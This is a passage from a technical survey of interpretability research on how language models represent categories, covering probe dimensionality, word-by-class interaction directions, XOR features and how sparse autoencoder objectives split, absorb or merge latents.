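An older experiment avoids the shared negatives because its probes had to tell all the categories apart at once. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, studied two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They projected each word's activation onto d dimensions and trained the projection together with a small neural network that used the result to predict one of 45 parts of speech. They looked for the smallest d that gave an accuracy within five percentage points of the best.

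Between 4 and 10 dimensions were enough for the 45 parts of speech, depending on the model and layer. For 45 grammatical relations between pairs of words, such as subject and object, 3 to 6 were enough. The class means of 45 categories could span up to 44 dimensions.

As a control, the researchers assigned part-of-speech labels to words arbitrarily. The probe then usually needed 128 or 256 dimensions, so it could not fit just any 45 labels into a small space. At layer 1, it needed 14 dimensions for an untrained BERT and 5 for the trained model. Linear classifiers were slightly less accurate than the neural network classifier, so a little of the information was encoded nonlinearly.

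The five-point tolerance makes the spaces look smaller than they would if every category counted equally, because some parts of speech are so rare that a probe could miss them completely and lose almost no overall accuracy. The method also finds the smallest space sufficient for the probe, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Hernandez and Andreas removed small subspaces from BERT's last layer and tested whether the model could still make subjects and verbs agree. A three-dimensional subspace distinguished six verb forms from one another and from all other words. Removing it made BERT worse at choosing the right verb form, but barely changed how likely it was to put a verb in the right place. Four noun types took four dimensions, which is exactly K−1 if "not a noun" counts as a fifth category. Of these two families in the same layer, only the verbs were compressed.

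### Emotions and semantic scales

Psychologists often place emotions on a map with two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Language models seem to have a similar map. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that emotions form a circle in a plane fitted to a model's own ratings of valence and arousal. Directions in the emotion vectors predicted the ratings with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. However, a plane fitted to these ratings will naturally reflect them, and the circle does not show how much of each emotion vector lies outside the plane.

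In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions, using activations from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on Reddit comments. They used each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions. A two-dimensional map built from these distances matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

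But the map left out most of the variation. The participation ratio was about 17 for Gemma's 20 emotions, which could span at most 19 dimensions, and between 9 and 14 for Mistral's 16. Taken at face value, these figures imply almost no compression. The distance measure exaggerates the count, though. It is based on accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, and Gemma's averages were above 90% in every layer. Nearly all pairs of emotions therefore look about equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex, whatever their real arrangement. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and variation unrelated to emotion. Their result shows that valence and arousal are present, but does not establish how many emotion dimensions there are.

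A more direct measure shows that broad semantic scales are partly compressed. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. Each axis was the average difference in activations across ten pairs. If the axes were perpendicular and equally long, any three directions could explain only about 9% of their variance. The first three principal components explained over 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. The axes therefore overlap substantially, but more than half of their variance lies outside those three dimensions in both models.

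These axes are a family because their properties occur together. For example, people who call something beautiful also tend to call it soft. Cosine similarities between the axes closely followed the correlations in a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated 360 words on the same scales. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation along one axis, the model's judgements on other scales also shifted, as they should if the directions overlap, and the shift was larger for axes with more similar directions. Both these side effects and the intended effects were weaker in the 70B model, so the larger model was harder to steer, but its axes were not necessarily more independent.

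## Do models keep directions for particular items within a category?

English uses "walk" as both a noun and a verb. A model could represent the verb by adding a vector for "walk" to a vector for "verb", and the difference between the noun and verb representations would then be the same for every word. If that difference instead varies from word to word, information about part of speech spans more than one dimension, and the difference between the noun and verb class means captures only one. Linguists have a similar debate about people, in which usage-based theories hold that speakers store frequent words and phrases as wholes, even when the parts fully predict them. Houghton and colleagues looked for the equivalent in language models and found the most direct evidence so far for extra dimensions.

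### Measuring what is specific to one word in one class

For each word i and class c, they average the activations over all the contexts in which the word appears in that class, and split the average as in the earlier example of harms and contexts, except that β is now the category's part and α the word's:

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

With two classes, the interaction component γ for "walk" as a noun is the negative of γ for "walk" as a verb. The step from noun to verb for word i is therefore 2(β + γᵢ), where β and γᵢ are the verb values. β is the same for every word, and the γᵢ average to zero over the words. When all the γᵢ are zero, the steps have the same direction and length.

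Each average comes from a limited number of occurrences, and γ is the remainder, so its estimate includes their errors. If the error in γ is e, the expected squared length of the estimate is ‖γ‖² plus the average of ‖e‖², so it is positive even when there is no interaction. To remove this bias, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences into two random halves, estimate γ in each half, and take the inner product of the two estimates, (γ + e₁)·(γ + e₂). The errors are independent and average zero, so the expected value is ‖γ‖². They use the same method for α and β, then express each component's squared length as a share of the total for all three. Repeating the split 200 times gives an interval for each share.

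The method was tested on synthetic activations with known components. With 24 observations per word and class, it estimated an interaction share of 0.100 as 0.101. When there was no interaction, it reported one about 5% of the time, as expected for a 95% interval. Smaller samples are less reliable. With ten observations, 5% of the cases without an interaction still gave an estimated share above 0.064.

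### An artificial language

The artificial language has 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts, and each word occurs 24 times in each class. The scores for the next token are a weighted sum of four vectors, one each for the word, the class, the word-class pair and the context. When the pair's weight is zero, word and class contribute separately. Houghton and colleagues varied the weights, the number of dimensions in the word-class interaction, the width of the network's hidden layer (8 to 256) and its activation function (linear or ReLU). With five random starts for each combination, this took 37,800 training runs.

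In the ReLU networks, the interaction took a larger share of the hidden layer as the layer got wider. Each doubling of the width raised the ratio of this share to the rest by about 37%. Spreading the interaction over more dimensions had little effect by itself, but narrow layers lost more of an interaction that needed many dimensions. Narrow networks trained on the same language also differed more from each other. The share taken by the word component typically differed by 0.70 between two networks of width 8, compared with 0.16 at width 32.

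ReLU networks often formed an interaction even in languages where none was planted. The interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected from false positives. This happens because a ReLU applied to a sum differs from the sum of separate ReLUs. Suppose "walk" and "verb" each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is, so its output is specific to the combination. A linear network cannot do this at any width, because its hidden layer only adds the contributions. The accidental interactions were small, with a median share of 0.006 at the greatest width, but they mean that finding an interaction in a language model does not prove that the training text contained anything specific to that word in that class.

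### Six language models

Houghton and colleagues then measured six language models from two families. The three Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The three OPT-BabyLM models had trained repeatedly on a corpus of about 100 million words, chosen to resemble the language available to children. The researchers took their test words from annotated English texts. For part of speech, they used 78 words that each occurred at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. For grammatical role, they used 49 nouns that each occurred at least ten times as a subject and at least ten times as an object.

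The shares at the last layer, across the six models, were:

| Component | Part of speech | Grammatical role |
|---|---|---|
| Word, α | 0.657–0.846 | 0.828–0.904 |
| Class, β | 0.050–0.098 | 0.039–0.078 |
| Interaction, γ | 0.096–0.245 | 0.045–0.094 |

For part of speech, the interaction was about 1.4 to 3 times as large as the class component in every model. For grammatical role, the two were similar. The values for role in the smaller family are less certain because they are close to what the method can produce by chance from ten observations. These shares exclude variation between contexts, which makes up 56–72% of the variation in a word's activations. The interaction accounts for only 2–8% of the total variation.

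We can also use the shares to estimate the typical cosine between the noun-to-verb steps of two different words. It is about ‖β‖²/(‖β‖² + ‖γ‖²), where ‖γ‖² is an average over words. For part of speech, this is between 0.25 and 0.41, depending on the model. There is a common verb direction, but most of the difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb lies in directions that other words do not share.

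The common direction can still be important. It is a single direction with a share of 0.05 to 0.10, whereas the interaction for 78 words can spread over up to 77 dimensions. If it were spread evenly over all 77, even the largest interaction would have a share of only about 0.003 in each. Houghton and colleagues do not report how many dimensions the interactions fill, so their results show that there are extra dimensions but not how many.

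For part of speech, between 76% and 89% of the interaction lies outside the space spanned by the word and class vectors. The word and class components barely overlap, and removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the word component intact. An engineer could therefore delete the common verb direction with almost no effect on which word the activation represents, but much of the information about the word's part of speech would remain.

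### Can a probe read the class from the interaction?

To test this, Houghton and colleagues removed the common class direction from every activation in the largest model of each family. They then trained a separate linear probe for each word, for example to distinguish noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. On held-out occurrences, the average accuracy for part of speech was 0.94 in Pythia and 0.90 in OPT-BabyLM. For grammatical role, it was 0.84 and 0.80. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 0.50.

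Each word needs its own probe here, because a direction that identifies verb uses of "walk" may identify noun uses of another word. To tell verbs from nouns with these directions, a later layer would also have to use the identity of the word. That is plausible, since the word is the largest component of the activation, but the experiment does not show that any layer does so.

The class might also be readable simply because activations carry traces of the preceding words. Noun uses of "walk" often follow "a", and verb uses often follow "to". To estimate how much this matters, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map from each token's activation to the next token's, using only other words. Applied to the test words, the map explained 8–21% of the interaction at the last layer. A small neural network did no better. But a map fitted to other words can capture only the effects that context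 has on words in general, so the remaining 79–92% could still come from the way context changes the meaning of each particular word.

A harder objection is that differences in meaning could explain the interaction for part of speech. "Bear" as a noun and "bear" as a verb are different words with the same spelling, and even "a walk" and "to walk" differ a little in sense. A model that distinguishes these senses would show an interaction without having any special representation of "bear" as a verb. Grammatical role is a better test, because "dog" means the same thing whether the dog bites or is bitten. The interaction is smaller for grammatical role but remains, as we would expect if meaning explains only part of the result for part of speech. Comparing words whose two uses are close in meaning with words whose uses are unrelated would help to separate the explanations.

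Accurate probing also doesn't show that a model uses the information. One way to test this is to remove the information, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes experiments that do so for part of speech. Houghton and colleagues did not try removing the interaction, but when they multiplied the last layer's activations by the output matrix, the interaction kept roughly the same share of the resulting scores. It therefore reaches the model's predictions, which is expected because different words follow "a walk" and "they walk". It is still unknown whether earlier layers use the interaction to determine the part of speech. The evidence is also limited to two distinctions in English, each with two classes, and to models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

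### The XOR of two unrelated features

An earlier puzzle concerns interactions between features that have nothing to do with each other. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If we write the features as a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, the average activation for each combination is

M(a, b) = μ + a·u + b·w + ab·v.

The vector v is the interaction component, and XOR depends only on the product ab. If v is zero, the four averages form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If v points out of the plane of u and w, a probe can read XOR from it, as long as there isn't too much noise.

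In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) looked for such directions in Llama-2-13B. The inputs were true and false statements about where cities are, with and without "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on the activation at the final full stop detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true. A model has no obvious use for that combination. Other pairs of features gave similar results.

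Comments on the post report weaker effects in other experiments, so the effect is evidently not universal. The baseline for XOR is 75% if the four combinations of a and b are equally common, because a probe that reads "a or b" is already right in three of them. In Pythia-70M, one group beat 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. Another commenter used a different model and combined the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but the best probe for XOR reached only 75%.

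One of the two main explanations is that models really compute such combinations. "Not" reverses whether a statement is true, so the XOR of "not" with some other feature may be useful. A model might also compute many combinations early on, before it has the information that determines which ones later layers will use. The other explanation is that each feature is written slightly differently when the other is present. For example, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) may help write both features, and contribute less to each when both are present.

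Probing can't distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same geometry. The last two terms of the formula equal b(w + a·v), so the direction for b shifts with a. Saying that there is an XOR direction therefore describes the same arrangement as saying that the direction for "not" depends on the name. The explanations differ on why v exists and whether anything uses it.

Random processing is a third possibility. Marks repeated the probing on a copy of Llama-2-13B with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone did not explain the result. However, a later experiment shows how easily XOR can appear as a by-product. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with one ReLU layer to compute the AND of every pair of 100 yes-or-no inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The main setup used 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron gave every input one of two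 weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, instead of being reserved for particular pairs.

For any two inputs a and b, this produces four groups of neurons. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, their outputs after the ReLU are:

| a, b | P: both weights 0.1 | Q: 0.1 for a, −0.25 for b | R: −0.25 for a, 0.1 for b | S: both weights −0.25 | (20/3)(Q + R − 2S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
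| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is XOR, although the training task was AND. Other combinations of the four groups give any other function of a and b. In a real network, the other active inputs add noise, which a readout can reduce by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values, and the trained readouts still followed a similar pattern. So if few inputs are active at once, a wide ReLU layer makes many combinations linearly readable without learning any specific one.

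Reading XOR in this setup takes much larger weights than reading a single input, which fits the idea that such directions are real but weak. Linear probes do not recover some combinations well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear probes with probes that multiply two linear readouts together. On a task about agreement between tokens in Pythia models, the multiplying probes scored 17 to 20 percentage points higher on AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones.

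The by-product explanation probably accounts for part of what Houghton and colleagues found. With two words and two classes, their interaction is the XOR of "which word" and "which class". But as a share, the part-of-speech interactions in language models are at least sixteen times as large as the median accidental interaction in their widest ReLU networks. This makes it less likely that the interactions are purely accidental, though the comparison is not decisive because transformers have many more nonlinear steps in which accidents can build up.

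### Subclasses that the labels do not require

Classifiers provide a different kind of evidence, because their training labels determine exactly which distinctions they need to make. A network trained only to separate animals from vehicles doesn't need to distinguish cats from dogs, and neural collapse would suggest that it no longer distinguishes them in the last layer.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) tested this by training a network on coarser labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It reports that each label still had visible subgroups even after the network's activations appeared to have collapsed, with very little variation within a label relative to the distance between labels. Automatically clustering the last layer's activations could reconstruct the original classes.

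How much of this structure a network keeps depends on its activation function. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of inputs, two for each label. Some networks used ReLU and others used tanh, which levels off in both directions. Both kinds learned the labels. During training, groupings of the clusters that the task did not require became easier to read from the ReLU networks and harder to read from the tanh networks.

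The difference comes from how the weights change. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so a neuron that starts out responding slightly more to one cluster comes to respond to it even more. A tanh neuron learns least from inputs to which it already responds strongly, whether positively or negatively, which evens out its responses to clusters with the same label. Alleman and colleagues confirmed this by capping the ReLU at 1. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, so the ReLU's lack of an upper limit preserves the subclasses, not its kink at zero. They found the same difference, to varying degrees, in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and another dataset with the classes merged in pairs.

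They also took the step from one label to the other in each cluster and measured the average cosine between these steps. This is the same quantity as the cosine between different words' steps from noun to verb. The steps were more nearly parallel in tanh networks. Most language models use activation functions that, like ReLU, have no upper limit, so these experiments would lead us to expect steps that vary from word to word.

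However, subclass structure is not an interaction. A cat is always an animal, so there is no "cat as a vehicle" to compare it with, and the network's separate direction for cats corresponds to α in the decomposition. These experiments show that networks keep items within a category apart even when nothing requires it, but not that information about the category itself takes up extra dimensions.

### When do item-specific directions appear?

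Depth has the clearest effect in language models. The interaction's share was below 0.01 at layer 0, before any attention, in all six models Houghton and colleagues measured. This is almost inevitable because "walk" starts with the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. The share then rose through the layers as the models incorporated context and applied more nonlinear steps. An analysis of an early layer could therefore find one common verb direction and miss the variation that develops later.

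Wider layers held more of the interaction in the artificial language, but the language models show no such trend. As width increased from 768 to 2,048 dimensions, the share for part of speech went from 0.235 to 0.248 to 0.246 in Pythia, and from 0.099 to 0.126 to 0.108 in OPT-BabyLM. The most likely reason is that 768 dimensions are already enough for these interactions, whereas 8 or 16 were not enough in the artificial language.

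An interaction between word and class requires non-linearity, at least in a network that receives them as separate inputs, but non-linearity does not guarantee a large interaction. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent processes were nonlinear and had more than enough dimensions to represent interactions, yet they represented almost none. This is compatible with the accidental interactions in the artificial language, because a 0.006 share of the variance would not show up in a count of the dimensions that hold 95% of it.

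Larger interactions seem to arise only when the data makes them useful. Shai and colleagues created such data by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its estimates of the five processes become dependent on each other, and representing the processes separately loses information. The transformers still stayed close to the compact form with 20% of tokens replaced, and expanded well beyond it only with more noise.

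If usage-based theories apply to language models, a word could gain its own verb direction simply because it often appeared as a verb in the training text. The Pythia models had processed about a hundred times as much text as the OPT-BabyLM models, and their interactions for part of speech were about twice as large at every width. But the two families also differ in architecture and in the kind of text they were trained on, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition. The artificial language can't either, because every word in it occurred equally often in every class. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text in which "walk" is a verb ten times, a thousand times or a hundred thousand times, and measure whether the step from "walk" as a noun to "walk" as a verb moves further from the common direction as the count rises.

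## Do sparse autoencoders find extra features or create them?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to offer a quicker way to look for extra features, but the number of latents they return for a category may depend more on the SAE than on the model. SAEs often return many latents for one category, and the objective they minimise can split one feature into many latents or merge several features into one latent.

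### What the objective rewards

Write an SAE's reconstruction of an activation h as ĥ = b + Σ zⱼuⱼ, where b is a constant vector called the bias, latent j has a direction uⱼ of length 1, and its value zⱼ cannot be negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses the standard objective, which is the average over all inputs of

‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ Σ zⱼ.

The constant λ sets the price of latent values.

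Suppose a French text about a dog adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activation, one for French and one for dogs. Two latents, one along each vector, reconstruct their sum with a total value of 2. A single latent that points along the sum needs a value of only √2 (about 1.41). If the dictionary has room, a latent for "French text about a dog" therefore lowers the loss, even though the model has no such feature.

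The same argument applies to any input that activates two latents. Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary can reach the lowest possible loss with one latent for each data point. It needs fewer if several activations lie on the same ray from the bias, because they can share a latent, or if some lie within a distance λ of the bias, because those need none. If every text about March produced an activation on the same ray, March would get one latent. In practice, the activations also vary with the rest of the text, and a larger dictionary can keep dividing them.

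Even a single feature can take two latents. A feature such as sentiment can be above or below its typical value, but latents cannot be negative. When λ is small, the best SAE for a one-dimensional variable uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise, it uses two latents that point in opposite directions. Researchers have found such opposite pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values.

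### Splitting

Some splits are informative. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with two latents for words that start with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. Capitalized and lowercase words are different tokens, so distinguishing them can be useful to the model.

Other splits have no obvious meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model tracks whether the correct name came first or second, and vectors computed from labels were enough to control this two-valued attribute. But SAEs trained on activations from one attention head spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired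 on a small, mostly separate group of sentences with the same name order, and the groups had no clear meaning.

SAEs trained from different random starts or on different data found similar groups more often than chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The groups might reflect real differences that nobody labelled. However, Makelov and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that splitting can happen without such differences. They drew activations from two equally common, perfectly round clouds, so the only structure was which cloud a point came from. The ideal SAE would have two latents, but for any sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data, a suitable random dictionary with enough latents has a lower loss. Two latents can capture the centres of the clouds but little of the scatter around them, and the extra latents describe some of that scatter.

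SAEs can also find far too few latents and miss most of a family that the model uses, as happened with the same attention head. The head's activations contain both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either one affects the output by a similar amount. The SAEs found a latent for almost all of the 216 names in the non-repeated role, but for at most 22 in the repeated role, even with 8,192 latents. The vectors for the repeated names were only slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the vectors for the non-repeated names, the SAEs found more of the repeated ones.

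### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four perpendicular features of length 1 in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it appeared only when its parent did. This time the SAE learned one latent that activated for the parent only when the child was absent, and another that pointed along the sum of both features.

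| Input | Share of inputs | Total latent value, separate latents | Total latent value, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbed code needs only one active latent when the child is present. It can combine parent and child in that latent without error because the child never appears without the parent.

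A Gemma 2 2B SAE has a latent that fires on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has only about a fifth of the general latent's cosine similarity with a first-letter probe, but the latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A count of latents for initial letters therefore depends on whether it includes latents like the one for "short".

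### Hedging

Hedging is the reverse problem, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. If the SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best direction is the first principal component of the activations. The parent's variance is 0.1875, the child's is 0.0475, and their covariance is 0.0375, so this component points about 14° away from the parent, towards the child. If the features were independent, their covariance would be zero and the latent would match the parent exactly.

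Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion with the penalty included. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the model's own directions are perpendicular. In this calculation, two equally common features that tend to occur together merge into a single latent pointing halfway between them. Exclusive categories have negative covariance, so a single latent for two equally common weekdays would point from one day towards the other. It would represent the difference between them rather than either day by itself.

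### When is one latent per category stable?

Dorrell derives conditions that the latents in any optimal dictionary must meet. Separate latents for a parent and child that fire together always violate these conditions, unless their directions are identical. Splitting and absorption both avoid the violation by turning the hierarchy into exclusive categories. After absorption, the parent latent represents "any member without its own latent". So if an SAE has a latent for March but none that fires on every month, that is no evidence that the model lacks a general feature for months.

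Exclusive categories do much better. Let qⱼ be the probability of category j, q₀ the probability that the family is absent, and θₖⱼ the angle between the dictionary directions for categories k and j. If q₀ is above zero, a code with one latent per category passes exactly when, for every k,

Σ_{j≠k} qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1.

To derive this, divide each latent's value by its average and subtract 1. An input without any category then gives a list of −1s. An input in category j gives the same list, except that entry j is 1/qⱼ − 1. The general condition is that the list of −cos θₖⱼ must be a weighted average of the lists for inputs on which latent k is inactive. Matching entry j requires a weight of qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) on category j, and any remaining weight goes to inputs where the family is absent. The weights must add up to 1, so their sum over categories can't exceed 1. If some member is always present,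 no inputs lack the family, so the sum must be exactly 1. With perpendicular or positively aligned directions, the sum is then at most 1 − qₖ, so the code is unstable.

The table shows the sum for each of the three kinds of harmful request (fraud, hacking and weapons) when all three are equally common.

| Training data | Perpendicular directions | Directions 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs each, 70% harmless | 0.2, passes | 0.3, passes |
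| One third each, none harmless | 0.67, fails | 1, passes |

Without harmless text, the bias can move to the centre of the three categories. Each latent then only needs to cover the distance from the centre, so its value falls from 1 to about 0.82, and the three latents span two dimensions instead of three. Two SAEs trained on the same model can therefore give different angles and numbers of dimensions for the same family just because only one was trained on harmless text.

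The number of latents can change too. As λ approaches zero, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. I calculate that this median lies exactly on the most common kind of harm if the model's three directions are perpendicular, some harm is always present, the most common kind makes up at least 46% of the inputs, and the other two are equally common. That kind then needs no latent, so the autoencoder represents the family of three with two latents.

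The conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one. They also assume that the SAE can choose the best latent values for each input, which a simple encoder usually can't. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the pairwise condition on the kind of text used for training. But the test is lenient, because a single token that activates the child without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass.

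In Python code, one latent fires on indentation and another fires only on some of the same spaces, so the second looks like a child of the first. This relationship does not always hold on other kinds of text. In English prose, the first latent responds to stray spaces and the second to islands and beaches. An apparent hierarchy between latents may therefore exist only in the data on which it was measured.

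### Which latents belong together?

If several latents can stand for one category, it makes sense to count groups of latents. One way to find groups is to compare dictionary directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the circles of days and months. Another is to train a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues describe a case where this split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

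In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) group latents by the inputs that activate them together. For any set of inputs, they list the latents active on all of them, then find every input that activates all those latents. These groups form a lattice, in which larger groups of latents go with smaller sets of inputs. In their example, pictures of tigers activate latents 1, 2 and 4, but latent 4 also activates on cars. The lattice allows a latent to belong to several groups, though the groups need not match human concepts.

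Their theory also gives a purely geometric reason why one category may need several latents. In a standard SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can isolate a category only if one such boundary separates it from everything else. If a category lies in the middle of a plane and others form a closed ring around it, at least three latents must fire together to pick it out, even though the model uses only two dimensions.

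It is also unclear when two latents count as the same feature. In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can disagree completely. Two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. They measure how similar the activations are with

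ρ = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²]),

where E is the average over inputs. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output would be ρ times the cosine between the effects of their directions. The halves of a split latent never fire together, so this measure would treat them as unrelated even if they push the output in the same direction.

To compare whole dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues distribute each latent's energy, its average squared value, over the latents of another SAE. They minimize the total dissimilarity between paired latents, weighted by the energy assigned to each pair, with a small added term that favors spreading the energy out. In the ideal case, when a latent splits into four equally active parts, each receives a quarter of its energy and has a ρ of only 0.5 with the original. In the absorption example, the merged latent would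 receive 20% of the parent's energy.

In practice, the matches are often lopsided. Two SAEs for a tiny story-writing model each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". Nearly 99% of the first latent's energy was matched to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. In SAEs for three larger models, the weakest latents, which held about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different random starts. The strongest, which held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%. A long list of weak latents for one category is therefore especially unlikely to reappear if someone retrains the SAE.

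### SAEs with random directions

If an SAE's directions reflect the model's features, replacing them with random ones should make it perform much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. One version had random dictionary directions that stayed fixed during training. A second had a random encoder, the part that determines what each latent responds to, with everything in it fixed except the thresholds. A third could adjust its directions, but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

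The third version came close to a fully trained SAE. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions scored 0.88 for the third version and 0.90 for the trained SAE. The third version also did about as well as the trained SAE in tests of editing facts.

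But "nearly random" overstates how random this version is. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, nearly thirty times what is typical for two random directions in a space this size. The completely fixed versions are a stricter test, and they explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. Learned directions also matter for control. When Makelov and colleagues fixed the directions of SAEs trained on their name task, the SAEs became much worse at editing the model's behaviour.

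The most worrying result for counting latents is that sparse autoencoders with fixed random directions classified texts as accurately as ones with trained directions when using only the single best latent. At one sparsity setting, both were 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder could still learn when each latent should fire, and among 74,000 latents some will match almost any label by chance. Finding latents that respond to months is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents months along those directions.

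### Nested dictionaries and artificial data

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose an inner dictionary has a latent for the parent but none for the child. If the parent's latent does not activate when the child is present, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs, so the training loss penalizes absorption. But hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents, as the inner one does. In the example above, its loss would be lowest with a parent latent tilted 14° towards the child. Nesting should therefore reduce absorption but may increase hedging.

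Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that nested dictionaries have much less absorption and splitting than other designs on a standard set of tests, with competitive reconstruction. Redundant and composite latents remain, and the latents still vary between training runs. To find a stable core, they trained a nested SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B seven times. After each run, they considered only the latents in the smallest dictionary and kept those that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token loss. The last two selections shared 197 latents.

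The 197 latents in this core remained useful after the rest of the SAE was retrained. But the last run did not rediscover them from scratch, because each run started with the encoder directions from the previous selection and kept them fixed.

Artificial data offers a more direct check, since the features are known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs, including the nested one, recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the most common features.

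This is a hard test because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.44, compared with a signal of about 1. Recovery is still possible in such a crowded space, since the fourth design found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. The features were also independent, so there was no hierarchy for nesting to preserve. SynthSAEBench is better suited to testing whether an SAE returns the right number of latents for a family, because its artificial data includes exclusive, co-occurring and parent–child features.

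### What would make a latent count informative?

A useful control would be to train an SAE with the same settings on artificial activations that match the real ones in each category's mean and covariance but have no other structure. Suppose March gets forty latents in the real data. If it gets thirty-eight in the artificial data, splitting is enough to explain nearly all of them, but if it gets four, the difference needs another explanation. That difference should also persist across random starts, dictionary sizes and values of λ, since each can change the count.

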